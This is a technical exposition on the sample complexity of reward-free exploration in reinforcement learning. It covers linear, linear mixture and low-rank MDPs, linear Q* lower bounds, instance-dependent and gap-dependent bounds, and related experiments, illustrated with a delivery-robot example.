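Each entry of the hidden vector θ is either +μ or −μ, for a small known number μ. The agent wants the setting that makes heads most likely. That setting turns each dial by 1/√d in the direction given by the sign of its entry in θ, which raises the probability of heads by √d × μ. If d is 100 and μ is 0.005, the gain is 0.05.

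To come close to that gain, the agent must learn most of the signs. It can turn one dial fully and the others not at all, which tests one sign with a bias of 0.005 and takes on the order of 1/μ² = 40,000 tosses. It can also turn several dials at once, but that does not help. A toss provides information about dial i in proportion to μ²φᵢ², and the φᵢ² add up to 1, so each toss has a fixed amount of information to divide among the dials. Learning 100 signs takes on the order of d/μ², or 4 million tosses. Since the gain at stake is ε = √d × μ, this is

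d/μ² = d²/ε².

The second factor of d arises because the agent can combine the dials. If it could turn only one dial at a time, a dial could make a difference of 0.05 points only if its own bias were 0.05. Finding the signs of 100 such dials takes about 40,000 tosses, or d/ε². When the agent can turn all the dials together, many smaller biases can add up to a difference of that size, so it must learn biases √d times smaller.

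To turn the bandit into an MDP, let the agent choose its setting at the first step. Heads leads to a state that pays 1 point at every later step, and tails leads to one of d states that pay nothing. The agent knows these rewards from the start. As in the tabular construction with the good room and the bad room, ε/H takes the place of ε, and the lower bound becomes

d²H²/ε²

episodes for a single known reward. The constant in the proof is about four billionths, and the statement excludes no algorithm unless ε/H is below about 0.00006. Like the tabular lower bounds, it describes how the cost grows at very fine accuracies.

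Wagenmaker and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, an agent gains nothing by directing its exploration towards a known reward. Their reward-free algorithm also improved on earlier methods for learning a single known reward. The computationally efficient ones needed on the order of d³ episodes, and those that needed only on the order of d² were too slow to run.

### How this fits with the tabular price

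Every tabular MDP is also a linear MDP with d = SA features, one for each state-action pair. Each feature is 1 when the agent takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise, so every reward is linear in the features. The linear result is still compatible with the extra factor of S in the tabular case, because the two results concern different worst cases. The table leaves out H and ε and gives the values for the robot's original building, which has 24 locations and four moves.

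| Worst case over | One known reward | Every reward |
|---|---|---|
| tabular MDPs | SA = d (96) | S²A = d²/A (2,304) |
| all linear MDPs with d = SA | d² (9,216) | d² (9,216) |

Linear MDPs include problems where the agent has infinitely many actions and can combine the features as it likes. Including these problems raises the worst-case sample complexity for one known reward from d, in the tabular subclass, to d². The worst case for every reward rises only by a factor of A, from d²/A to d². Within the tabular subclass, reward-free exploration still needs a factor of S more samples than learning for one known reward, and rewriting a tabular MDP as a linear MDP doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to explore it.

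A price can therefore persist in linear MDPs where learning for one reward is easier than in the worst case. Environments with few actions are candidates, since the lower bound depends on a continuous choice of settings. The upper bound leaves room for this. In full, its main term is

(dH⁵/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)),

which resembles the tabular bracket S + log(1/δ). The d inside the bracket pays for all the value functions that the agent might need.

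Features reduce the number of episodes most when there are far fewer features than states. For the campus with a million delivery points, the tabular rate for covering every reward gives about 10¹⁷ episodes at ε = 0.5. The best rate for linear MDPs gives about 6 million, although it covers a much smaller set of rewards.

### The remaining factor of H

The two bounds of Wagenmaker and colleagues differ by H³, a factor of 8,000 for a 20-step episode, and they expected that both could be improved. In 2021, Chen, Hu, Yang and Wang had already obtained a bound with a lower power of H, d³H⁴/ε², but it had an extra factor of d. Hu, Chen and Huang (2023) removed that factor in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs*, reaching d²H⁴/ε².

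Their algorithm gives less weight to transitions where the next state's value could vary a lot. It also removes the division by H from Wang and colleagues' artificial reward, so the agent pursues uncertain places more aggressively. The factor of d disappears because exploration and planning use error bounds of different sizes. The exploration bound has β on the order of d√H, while the planning bound needs only √(dH), which is √d times smaller. The average error during exploration is about √(d³H⁴/K) after K episodes. Dividing by √d gives √(d²H⁴/K) for planning, which falls to ε after d²H⁴/ε² episodes.

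Hu and colleagues also raised the lower bound to d²H³/ε². Suppose an algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy after K episodes. It could then follow that policy for several times K further episodes, losing at most ε in each and so at most on the order of εK in total. But in an environment constructed in earlier work, every algorithm loses at least about √(d²H³K) in total over that many episodes. Both can be true only if K is at least on the order of d²H³/ε². This argument applies to an agent that knows its reward, so it also applies to one that doesn't.

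*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that matches this rate for one known reward. Its total loss over K episodes is about d√(H³K), so its average loss falls to ε after about d²H³/ε² episodes. The reward-free upper bound is higher by a factor of H, and whether that factor is necessary still appears to be an open question in 2026. In the tabular case, by contrast, Ridel and Cohen describe the reward-free rate as fully characterised up to logarithmic factors.

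| Result for linear MDPs | Rewards served | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2020) | every linear reward | d³H⁶/ε² |
| Zanette and colleagues (2020) | every linear reward | d³H⁵/ε² |
| Chen, Hu, Yang and Wang (2021) | every linear reward | d³H⁴/ε² |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022) | every linear reward | d²H⁵/ε² + d^4.5 × H⁶/ε |
| Hu and colleagues (2023) | every linear reward | d²H⁴/ε² |
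| He and colleagues (2023) | one known reward | d²H³/ε² |
| Lower bound, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022) | one known reward | d²H²/ε² |
| Lower bound, Hu and colleagues (2023) | one known reward | d²H³/ε² |

Reward-free exploration in linear MDPs is therefore proven to need between 1 and H times as many samples as learning for a single known reward. Hu and colleagues say the gap arises because, without a reward, the agent cannot estimate the variance of the next state's value. RF-Express gets around this problem in tabular MDPs, and they suggest that a similar idea might work in linear MDPs.

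### When the agent knows the ingredients but not the mixture

A related model reverses what the agent knows. Suppose the robot's manufacturer supplies three simulators of the building: one with dry floors, one with wet floors and one with crowded corridors. The real building behaves like a blend of the three, in unknown proportions. This is a linear mixture MDP, in which

P(s′ | s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s′ | s, a) + … + θ_d φ_d(s′ | s, a).

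The agent knows the ingredients φᵢ and has to learn only the d weights θᵢ, whereas the robot on the campus knew the proportions and had to learn about the shuttles. Some papers call the mixture model a "linear kernel MDP", after the transition kernel, another term for the transition probabilities. Kernel methods in machine learning are different and can amount to using infinitely many features, in which case a bound in terms of d is useless.

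Zhang, Zhou and Gu (2021) point out in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that rewards in a linear mixture MDP need not be linear. Once the robot knows the three weights, it knows every transition probability, so an adversary cannot expose gaps in the robot's knowledge by choosing which locations to reward.

Exploring is harder in one respect, because what the agent can learn from a move depends on the value function. If all three simulators predict the same average value after a move, observing that value reveals nothing about the weights. Without a reward, the agent has no value function to use. Zhang, Zhou and Gu's algorithm therefore picks, for each state and action, the value function the agent is most uncertain about, and uses the size of that uncertainty as the artificial reward. The agent fits the weights to the values this function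 assigns to the observed next states. For time-homogeneous transitions, their better version needs d(H + d)H⁴/ε² episodes.

In *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs*, Zhang, Zhang and Gu (2023) reduced this to d²H²/ε². If the total reward of an episode is at most 1, the rate is d²/ε² and depends on H only logarithmically. They proved a matching lower bound for reward-free exploration.

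The control panel gives the same lower bound for one known reward. Its probability of heads is a known function of the dial settings, weighted by the unknown entries of θ, so it is a linear mixture MDP as well as a linear MDP. Learning for one known reward can therefore take on the order of d²H²/ε² episodes, as many as reward-free exploration. In time-homogeneous linear mixture MDPs, the two need the same number of episodes in the worst case, up to constants and logarithms, with no extra factor of H.

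## What happens when the features describe only the values, or must be learned?

In a linear MDP, the features describe where every action leads. Features that predict only each action's value help far less. Wang and colleagues proved in 2020 that with such features, the number of episodes needed to prepare for every reward can double with each additional step in the episode. This happens even in deterministic environments, where learning for one known reward takes only a polynomial number of episodes. When the agent must learn features that describe the dynamics, the known bounds are still polynomial.

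### Features that predict only values

An agent can act optimally without knowing the transition probabilities if it knows Q*ₕ(s, a), the largest total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s at step h. At every step, it takes the action with the largest value.

The linear Q* assumption therefore concerns only these values. It requires that at every step h,

Q*ₕ(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⟩,

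where φ(s, a) is a known vector of d features and θₕ is a vector of d unknown weights. The weights depend on the reward, but the features do not. In reward-free exploration, the agent must be ready for every reward whose Q* has this form. Linear MDPs satisfy the assumption for all linear rewards, since the values of every policy are then linear in the features. The converse does not hold, because the transitions behind a linear Q* may be far from linear.

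### A vault behind one route in 275 billion

Suppose the delivery robot works in an archive where the corridor forks at every step. In an episode of H = 40 steps, it passes 38 forks, so there are 2³⁸ possible routes, or about 275 billion. One route ends in a vault, and all the others end in the same empty room. The vault has two doors, one leading to an inner room and the other leading nowhere useful. Nothing in the archive is random. The robot has a plan of the corridors, and the only things it doesn't know are which route ends in the vault and which door leads to the inner room.

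The hard instance from Wang and colleagues can be described as a building in which each choice at a fork has a feature vector of length 1. Any two vectors at the same step are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of at most 0.01. By a standard version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, k such vectors fit into 8 log(k)/0.01² dimensions. Fitting 2ᴴ vectors therefore takes about 55,000 × H features, or 2.2 million when H is 40.

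After the exploration, the staff announce a reward of half a point for reaching the inner room, plus rewards and penalties of at most 0.02 points at the forks. These small amounts make Q* linear. At each fork, let θₕ be half the feature vector of the correct choice. The correct choice then has a value of ½, and every other choice has a value within 0.005 of zero. The reward for a choice is its value minus the best value available at the next step, so the Bellman equation holds exactly.

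The robot can now use the tiny amounts and the known features to calculate which route leads to the vault. But the reward function is the same whichever door leads to the inner room, so a robot that has never been in the vault has to guess which door it is, and a wrong guess loses half a point.

If the robot tried a fraction f of the routes while exploring, it found the vault with probability f. Otherwise, it picks the right door with probability ½, so its overall chance of success is at most

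f + (1 − f)/2.

For a success probability of 0.9, f must be at least 0.8, which requires about 220 billion episodes, or about 7,000 years at one episode per second. In general, any reward-free algorithm needs on the order of 2ᴴ episodes to find a 0.1-optimal policy with probability 0.9.

In the tabular lower bounds, an agent needs the additional episodes to learn more about each place. Here the robot needs to visit the vault only once, but it uses nearly all of its episodes to find it.

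### Why a known reward makes the search short

A robot that sees the reward while it explores can use the tiny rewards to work out the unknown weights. Each reward gives it one equation, and d independent equations determine the d weights for a step.

Wen and Van Roy (2013) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*. The agent keeps every candidate for Q* that fits its observations so far. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value that any remaining candidate assigns. It then either collects the best possible total or learns the value of a state and action that its earlier observations did not determine. This removes at least one dimension from the set of candidates. There are d dimensions for each of the H steps, so the agent falls short of the best total in at most

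dH

episodes. If every episode starts in the same state, dH + 1 episodes must include at least one optimal run, and the agent can find it by comparing totals and then repeat it.

In the archive, dH is about 89 million, compared with 220 billion episodes for the reward-free robot. One more fork would raise dH by about 5 per cent and double the reward-free robot's episodes. With these constants, the gap appears only in episodes of about 28 steps or more. A 20-step episode has only 262,144 routes, fewer than the number of features, and the robot could try them all.

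### What a simulator changes

The reward-free robot's task would also be easy if it could start anywhere. A simulator, also called a generative model, lets an agent choose any state and action and see what follows, without first having to reach that state. For deterministic systems with linear Q*, Wang and colleagues gave a reward-free algorithm that needs only dH simulator queries.

For each step, the agent chooses at most d state-action pairs whose features form a basis, so the features of every other pair are weighted sums of the basis features. It queries the simulator to learn where these pairs lead. Once it is given the reward, the agent works backwards from the last step. It computes the value of each basis pair from the reward and the best value of the next state, then uses the same weighted sums to get the values of all other pairs.

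In the archive, the vault's two doors are the only choices at their step with nonzero features, so they form the basis. The robot uses the simulator to see where both doors lead. At the forks, the basis pairs probably won't include the route to the vault, but once the robot has the reward, it can compute that route's value from the values of the basis pairs.

A simulator makes much less difference in tabular MDPs, where the best known bounds for learning a single reward are nearly the same with and without it. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) point this out in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* and describe the reward-free result as the only earlier example of an exponential gap between learning with and without a simulator.

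### When one reward is exponentially hard too

When Wang and colleagues published their lower bound, nobody knew whether linear Q* was enough for learning a single reward in general. Later in 2020, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that it is not. Even with a simulator, an agent may need a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and H.

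The transitions in the construction are deterministic, and only the rewards at the last step are random. The problem is hard because there are so many actions, about 485 million for 2,561 features, and the same one is best in every state. To identify it, the agent can either try actions until it finds the right one or measure the random rewards at the last step, where the differences between actions are exponentially small. These differences grow by a constant factor with each step back towards the start, where choosing the wrong action loses at least a quarter of a point.

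Random rewards matter because they make the agent's value estimates noisy, and each step back can enlarge the error. In a system without randomness, the agent computes the values of its basis pairs exactly, so it can safely extend them to other pairs. The same paper gives an upper bound of H⁵dᴴ⁺¹/ε² queries for planning by least squares, which corresponds to an error that grows by a factor of about √d per step.

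If the best action in every state is clearly better than the second best, an agent with a simulator can solve the problem with a polynomial number of queries. Wang, Wang and Kakade proved that an agent without a simulator can still need exponentially many episodes under this condition. In their example, the best action is better by at least 1/24 of a point in every state, but every other action ends the episode with probability at least ½. The agent learns about the best action only by taking it or by reaching the last step, and its probability of reaching the last step of a 40-step episode is at most about one in 550 billion.

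Both constructions need exponentially many actions, while the archive has two. In *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021), Weisz, Szepesvári and György showed that the number of queries can be exponential once the number of actions reaches about d^(1/4) or √H, whichever is smaller. They also gave a planner that needs only polynomially many queries for deterministic transitions, random rewards and a fixed number of actions, though the degree of the polynomial grows with the number of actions. The planner uses a simulator only at states it has already encountered. Because transitions are deterministic, an agent without a simulator can return to these states by repeating its earlier moves, so it also needs only polynomially many episodes.

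| Environment with linear Q* | One reward, observed while exploring | Every reward |
|---|---|---|
| no randomness | at most dH suboptimal episodes | exponential |
| random rewards, fixed number of actions | polynomial | exponential |
| random rewards, number of actions growing with d and H | exponential | exponential |
| random transitions, fixed number of actions | open in 2021 | exponential |
| random transitions, exponentially many actions | exponential | exponential |

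Reward-free exploration is therefore known to need exponentially more samples than learning for a single reward when transitions are deterministic and either the rewards are deterministic too or the number of actions is fixed. In the other cases, the results for one reward do not quite show that this gap disappears, because they concern an agent that discovers the reward by acting, whereas a reward-free agent eventually receives the whole reward function. In both constructions with exponentially many actions, the reward function identifies the best action, so an agent that had the function from the start could find that action without exploring.

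### Learning the features

So far, the agent has known the features. On the campus with three shuttles, for example, the robot knew how likely each shuttle was to come after each move. Suppose instead that it knows only that there are three shuttles, and has a thousand candidate timetables, one of which gives the right probabilities. This is a low-rank MDP. Its transition probabilities have the same form as in a linear MDP, but the agent has only a class of candidate features that includes the true ones.

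Agarwal, Kakade, Krishnamurthy and Sun gave the first reward-free algorithm for low-rank MDPs in 2020, with a bound that grows as 1/ε¹⁰. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) reduced this to 1/ε² in *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning Under Low-Rank MDPs*. Their algorithm, RAFFLE, repeatedly fits a model to the observed transitions by maximum likelihood. It then computes an uncertainty bonus from the estimated features and follows the policy that collects the largest total bonus in that model.

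The estimated features may be wrong, so the bonus for a single action is not a reliable measure of uncertainty. But the total bonus over an episode bounds the model's error under any policy, up to a term that shrinks as data accumulate. RAFFLE stops when the largest possible total is small enough. The agent has then learned the transition probabilities accurately wherever a policy is likely to take it, so it can plan for any reward.

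If each step can pay up to 1 point, RAFFLE needs on the order of

H⁵d²A(d² + A)/ε²

episodes. For the campus, with three shuttles, four moves, 20 steps and ε = 0.5, that is about 6 billion, a thousand times the rate when the robot knows the timetable. The number of actions A enters because the agent no longer knows which actions are alike. With known features, trying d actions with independent features is enough to predict the rest, but with unknown features the agent may have to try them all. Cheng and colleagues also proved a lower bound of H³dA/ε² on the same reward scale. It contains the factor A too, so learning in low-rank MDPs is harder than in linear MDPs when there are many actions.

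For a single known reward, Cheng and colleagues compare RAFFLE with REP-UCB, an algorithm by Uehara, Zhang and Sun that needs H⁷d⁴A²/ε² episodes on this scale. The reward-free bound is lower, by a factor of about 1,100 for the campus. Reward-free exploration cannot actually need fewer episodes than learning for one reward, because an agent that is ready for every reward is also ready for any particular one. The older single-reward bound was therefore too high. Other single-reward algorithms may have better rates, as Cheng and colleagues note, but they require much more computation. In 2023, the upper and lower bounds still differed by a factor of H²d(d² + A), or 15,600 for the campus, which is too much to determine how many extra episodes, if any, reward-free exploration needs.

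### Exploring by ruling out value functions

A more general approach works with candidate value functions, which need not be linear. *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2022) introduced RFOLIVE, an algorithm that explores as if the reward were zero everywhere. Its candidates are differences between pairs of value functions, and it starts with the one that predicts the largest total reward from the starting state.

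The agent follows the policy that this candidate recommends. Since every reward is zero, a prediction of 5 points must be wrong at some step. The agent finds such a step, collects more data there, and discards every candidate whose predictions at that step are inconsistent with those at the next. It repeats this until no remaining candidate predicts much more than zero, and it keeps all the datasets.

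Once the agent receives the real reward, it adds that reward to each of the original value functions and tests the results on the saved datasets. It discards those that fail and follows the remaining one that predicts the highest value. The test works because the candidates during exploration included the difference between each wrong value function and the right one. If a wrong function overestimates the value, so does the difference, and the dataset that ruled out the difference also rules out the wrong function.

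Chen and colleagues need three assumptions. The first, realizability, is that for every reward the agent may face, the class of candidates contains the correct value function minus the immediate reward. The second, completeness, is that if the agent takes any candidate for the next step and computes the average best value it assigns after each action, the result is also in the class. A similar condition applies to differences between candidates. The third is a low Bellman eluder dimension, which limits how many rounds of elimination the agent needs. This dimension is roughly the length of the longest list of policies in which each can reveal an error that was almost undetectable under the earlier ones.

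Under these assumptions, RFOLIVE needs on the order of

(H⁷d_F + H⁵d_R) × D²/ε²

episodes, where D is the Bellman eluder dimension, and d_F and d_R measure the size of the classes of value functions and rewards. Compared with the single-reward algorithm on which it is based, the bound has an additional factor of H⁴, part of which only reflects a different reward scale. It has no exponential term. But the result concerns only the number of episodes, because searching through all the candidates is in general computationally infeasible.

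For low-rank MDPs, a version of RFOLIVE needs about

(H⁸d³ log|Φ| + H⁵d²d_R) × A/ε²

episodes, where |Φ| is the number of candidate feature maps. RAFFLE and RFOLIVE require different prior knowledge. On the campus, RAFFLE also needs candidates for where each shuttle drops the robot, but it then serves every reward. RFOLIVE can do without those candidates, but its bound grows with the variety of rewards it must serve.

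### How much of the dynamics the features must capture

Wang and colleagues concluded from their lower bound that features for reward-free exploration might have to encode information about the dynamics. Completeness is one way to do so, and the archive violates it. For example, a candidate might assign a value of 1 to one of the vault's doors and 0 to everything else at that step. One step earlier, the corridor into the vault should then have a value of 1, and the other 275 billion choices should have a value of 0. This is generally impossible with only 2.2 million features, because the features of the other choices span the whole space. Any weights that give zero for all of those choices also give zero for the corridor. For the reward that the staff announce, the tiny payments at the forks make up the difference, so the features can represent the right values without representing how the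 archive is connected.

Features satisfy completeness if, whenever the values at one step are linear in the features, the average best values one step earlier are linear too. This can hold even when the MDP is not linear. For such features, RFOLIVE needs about d³H⁸/ε² episodes to handle every linear reward. The 2020 algorithm of Zanette and colleagues has a lower rate for this class, but it requires that some policy can explore each direction in feature space sufficiently well, and its guarantee holds only for small ε. Chen and colleagues showed that reward-free exploration is possible without this exploration requirement.

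If the agent must also find these features from a list of candidates, the number of episodes needed is no longer polynomial in H and the logarithm of the number of candidates. Chen and colleagues proved this even for an agent with a simulator and a single known reward, so the difficulty is not specific to reward-free exploration. Low-rank MDPs avoid this difficulty because the average next value is linear in their true features for any value function, including one built from the wrong candidate. Under the weaker condition, this holds only for value functions built from the right features, which the agent does not yet know.

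Realizability and a low Bellman eluder dimension are enough for learning with a single reward, even without completeness. Chen and colleagues gave an example without completeness in which RFOLIVE fails, though another algorithm might succeed there. In 2022 they conjectured that realizability assumptions alone are not enough for any reward-free algorithm.

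## How well do worst-case bounds predict the cost in a particular environment?

In a particular environment, an agent can need tens of thousands of times fewer episodes than the worst-case rate. It is harder to predict how many times more episodes reward-free exploration needs than learning for a single known reward, because the worst-case ratio compares two different environments. The lift halls are the worst case for serving every reward, while the lobby with its many end rooms is the worst case for a single reward. Within one environment, reward-free exploration may need hardly more episodes than learning for a known reward, or far more than S times as many.

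Some bounds depend on features of the particular environment, such as how hard each state is to reach, as well as on S, A and H. The agent doesn't know these features in advance, but its algorithm adapts to them, and the bound describes how many samples the agent will need.

### Visits as a flow

Suppose the delivery robot passes three forks in a row, each with two branches, and arrives in one of eight end rooms with four doors each. Nothing is random, and the robot has to try every choice at least once. It can do this in 32 runs by going through a different door each time, because those runs also cover every branch at the forks. Using a separate run for each choice would take 46, since there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 choices at the forks and 32 doors.

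The runs behave like water flowing through pipes. Whatever enters a place must leave it again, each choice requires a minimum flow, and the cost is the smallest total that meets all the requirements. *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (2022) used such flows to learn a single reward in environments without randomness. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to random transitions. If cₕ(s, a) is the number of visits required and ρₕ(s, a) is the probability that an exploration policy makes such a visit in one episode, the cost is

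φ(c) = min over ρ of max cₕ(s, a) / ρₕ(s, a).

The maximum is taken over every combination of state, action and step that has a requirement. A combination that the policy reaches with probability ρ takes about c/ρ episodes to meet its requirement, and the combination that takes longest determines the total. Al-Marjani and colleagues proved that any method that meets all the requirements with probability at least 1 − δ needs at least (1 − δ)φ(c) episodes on average, even if it knows all the transition probabilities.

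CovGame works without being given the environment's transition probabilities. It treats exploration as a game in which an opponent places artificial rewards on the choices the agent has neglected, and the agent learns to collect them. For large coverage requirements, the number of episodes CovGame needs is within constant and logarithmic factors of φ(c).

### What easy exploration saves

For reward-free exploration, the agent needs visits in proportion to how reachable each place is. Let φ be the cost when the requirement for every action in a state is the highest probability with which any policy reaches that state at that step. It is at most SAH, or 1,920 for the robot. To serve every reward, Al-Marjani and colleagues' method needs, for small ε, on the order of

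φ × (H³ log(1/δ) + SH⁴) / ε²

episodes. In environments with small φ and for very small δ, this is fewer than the worst-case rate.

φ is small, for example, when the agent has little control over where it goes. If a crowd pushes the robot through the building regardless of its moves, how often it visits each place doesn't depend on its policy. It therefore visits places in the right proportions and only has to vary its moves, so φ is 4, the number of moves. Al-Marjani and colleagues also constructed environments where φ grows only as SᵅAH, for any α from 0 up to but not including 1. The requirements exclude places that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, as they did for Jin and colleagues.

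However, the S in the brackets remains. It accounts for the samples needed to learn the whole distribution over next states, and the bound does not adapt to how spread out that distribution is. The bound also has a large burn-in term, which for the robot alone exceeds the rate of RF-Express unless ε is below about a millionth of a point. The result shows that an agent can in principle benefit from an easy environment without knowing its reward, but it doesn't guarantee the robot any saving at ordinary accuracies.

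### When a known reward saves more

An agent with a known reward can benefit from the environment in a second way, because it can neglect places that only bad policies visit. Al-Marjani and colleagues' algorithm for one observed reward, PRINCIPLE, gradually narrows its exploration to policies that might still be the best. Where the reward-free bound requires visits in proportion to 1/ε², PRINCIPLE's bound uses

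1 / max(ε, Δ(π))²,

where Δ(π) is the amount by which policy π falls short of the best one.

Suppose every run through the basement lowers the robot's score by 2 points, and ε is 0.1. A policy that goes there in one run out of 20 loses only 0.1 points on average, so the robot can't ignore the basement entirely. For such a policy, the required number of visits is proportional to 0.05/0.1² = 5. Without a reward, the robot must be ready for an errand on which the basement route is nearly as good as the best one, so the required number is proportional to 1/0.1² = 100, which is 20 times as many visits. At ε = 0.01, it is 200 times as many.

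If most of the building is like the basement, reward-free exploration can therefore need more than S times as many samples as learning for a single known reward, where S, the worst-case factor, is 24 for the robot. This can happen even at very high confidence, where the ratio of the worst-case rates approaches 1. The worst-case comparison doesn't reflect this because, in the environment it uses for the single-reward case, knowing the reward gives the agent no hint about where to look.

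A limited list of rewards should fall between these cases, since the agent can ignore a place only if it is unimportant for every reward on the list. Russo and Vannella's *Multi-reward best policy identification* (2024) studies this problem. *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (2025), by Russo and Pacchiano, studies how to estimate the values of given policies instead of finding good ones. That can require less coverage, because places that none of the given policies visit don't affect the estimates. However, Chen and Zhang showed that, in the worst case, a long enough list multiplies the number of samples needed by the full factor of S, even if the list is public.

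### Few outcomes and little randomness

The reason for the factor of S disappears if each move has only a few possible outcomes, as in an ordinary building, and the agent knows this. Ménard and colleagues base RF-Express on an inequality for estimating a distribution over m outcomes, whose error term grows with m − 1. They set m to S because a move might lead to any state. RF-Express therefore keeps exploring as if every move had 24 possible outcomes, even if it never sees more than four.

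If the engineers could guarantee a limit of four, the robot could use m = 4, and the rest of the proof appears to carry over. Then log(1/δ) + S would become about log(1/δ) + 4. This would lower the ratio of reward-free to single-reward samples from 9.0 to about 2.3 at δ = 1 in 20, and from 2.7 to about 1.3 at δ = 1 in a million. These figures again omit constants and smaller logarithms.

If moves always have the same result and the robot knows this, it needs to try each move only once in each location. It can use each run to reach a place it has already found and try a new move there. After at most 96 runs, it has tried all 96 combinations of location and move and can plan perfectly for any errand. The worst-case rate for time-homogeneous transitions, S²AH²/ε², gives 3.7 million runs at ε = 0.5. A robot that already knows it must find room 12 may still have to try nearly all 96 combinations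 before it finds the right door, so in the worst case the ratio of runs needed without a known reward to runs needed with one is close to 1. If the right door is next to the lobby, the robot that knows its errand may finish after one run.

A little randomness does not change this much. If each move goes wrong with probability q, an agent that plans as if nothing went wrong loses at most about qH² points. For the robot, the loss stays below 0.5 points when q is below one in 800. Below that rate, it can try each move a few times, record the most common result and ignore the rest. For larger q, it has to estimate where the errors lead. Rare errors take fewer samples to estimate than coin tosses because their variance is lower, but this also helps an agent with a known reward. If an error can lead to many different places, preparing for every reward still requires more data than preparing for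 one.

### A clear gap between best and second best

So far, the accuracy ε has set how finely the agent must compare its options. A coarser comparison is enough if the best action is always clearly better than the alternatives. In *Gap-Dependent Unsupervised Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Braverman and Yang (2021) studied an agent that doesn't know its reward but knows a minimum gap ρ. Under every candidate reward, a suboptimal action in any state and at any step loses at least ρ points. Their example is Go, where the agent doesn't know whether Chinese, Japanese or Korean rules will decide the winner, but a wrong move may lose the game under any of them.

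Their algorithm, UCB-Clip, explores with a bonus that drops sharply once the agent has tried an action on the order of H⁴/ρ² times. By then, it has enough data to tell a best action from one that is worse by ρ, and its time is better spent elsewhere. For time-homogeneous transitions and one hidden reward, it needs

H³SA/(ρε) + H⁴S²A/ε

episodes, up to logarithms. Halving the tolerated error now doubles the number of episodes instead of quadrupling it.

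The remaining 1/ε comes from places that are hard to reach. If the robot enters a room with probability ε/ρ and a wrong move there loses ρ points, that mistake loses ε points per run on average, so the robot can't ignore the room. It needs on the order of H²/ρ² visits to find the right move. With ρ = 1 and H = 20, that is 400 visits. At ε = 0.05 the robot enters the room only once in 20 runs, so it needs 8,000 runs for each action. Wu and colleagues turned this argument into a lower bound of H²SA/(ρε) episodes. The dependence on ε disappears if the robot has a simulator.

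They contrast their result with learning for a known reward, where they say a constant gap makes the number of episodes almost independent of ε. That contrast seems too strong. Gap results for known rewards typically bound the total loss during learning, which grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, so the number of episodes needed to bring the average loss down to ε still grows as 1/ε. Their lower-bound construction also uses the same reward in every version of the environment. An agent that knew this reward from the start would have the same difficulty, so hiding a single reward need not require extra episodes there.

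When an adversary chooses among rewards with gap ρ, Wu and colleagues' bound has another factor of S in both terms, which they don't prove is necessary. The gap condition also excludes many reward sets that an engineer would want to cover. For example, if the staff may choose any weighting of two errands that call for different moves, the best move switches from one to the other at some weighting. Near that weighting, the two moves are almost equally good, so no positive gap holds for all weightings.

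Even where the condition holds, the robot gains little at ordinary accuracies. Because of the second term, UCB-Clip's bound is lower than the SAH³/ε² of Wu and colleagues' 2020 method only if ε is below 1/(HS), about 0.002 points. In a simulation with 10 states, 10 actions, 5 steps and a gap of 0.4, the error over 50,000 episodes fell faster than the worst-case rate. For that run, Wu and colleagues simplified the bonus and replaced its constants and logarithms with 1. They did not include an agent that knew the reward, so the simulation doesn't measure how many more episodes an agent needs when the reward is unknown.

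### What experiments have measured

The most direct comparison is the chain experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues. BPI-UCRL, the companion algorithm that had access to the reward, explored mainly the rewarding side. The same happened on a 21-by-21 grid with four moves, a 5 per cent chance of going the wrong way and a reward in a single cell.

Kaufmann and colleagues also recorded when each algorithm stopped on the chain, over 48 runs. They allowed RF-UCRL up to 100 million transitions and BPI-UCRL up to 1 million. These are upper limits, so their ratio of 100 doesn't measure how many more transitions RF-UCRL needed. Since the worst-case rates are equal, BPI-UCRL must have stopped earlier because of the particular environment, as in the basement example.

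Stopping times partly reflect how conservative a stopping rule is. BPI-UCRL stops when its upper and lower estimates of a single optimal value are within ε of each other. RF-UCRL stops only when its error bounds are small enough for every policy and every reward, and its model can be accurate long before then. The theorem behind RF-UCRL is far more conservative than the stopping rule. With the chain's parameters and no discounting, it guarantees that the algorithm stops within about 27 billion episodes at ε = 20. Every policy meets that accuracy, because the total reward in an episode is at most 20. The longest runs in the experiment had 5 million episodes.

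The 2020 paper on RF-Express contains no experiments. Kaufmann and colleagues did not vary the number of states, S, to test whether the measured ratio grows with S as the worst-case bounds predict.

In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace tables, researchers have mostly compared ways of exploring without a reward. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) uses forward-backward representations, a method for learning policies for all rewards at once. One network, F, represents where a policy will go from a given state and action, and another, B, represents the places it may reach. The product of their outputs estimates how often the policy will visit each place, with later visits counting less. When a reward arrives, the agent needs no further training. It adds up the outputs of B, weighted by the reward in each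 place, to get a vector z, then takes the action for which F and z have the largest product.

Earlier work usually collected the data for these networks with a separate exploration method. Armengol Urpí and colleagues instead train several copies of F and explore with a policy for which the copies' value estimates differ most. This resembles RF-UCRL, but uses the difference between estimates instead of a proven error bound. The copies share a single B because rotating F and B together leaves their product unchanged, so separately trained pairs could differ even without any real uncertainty.

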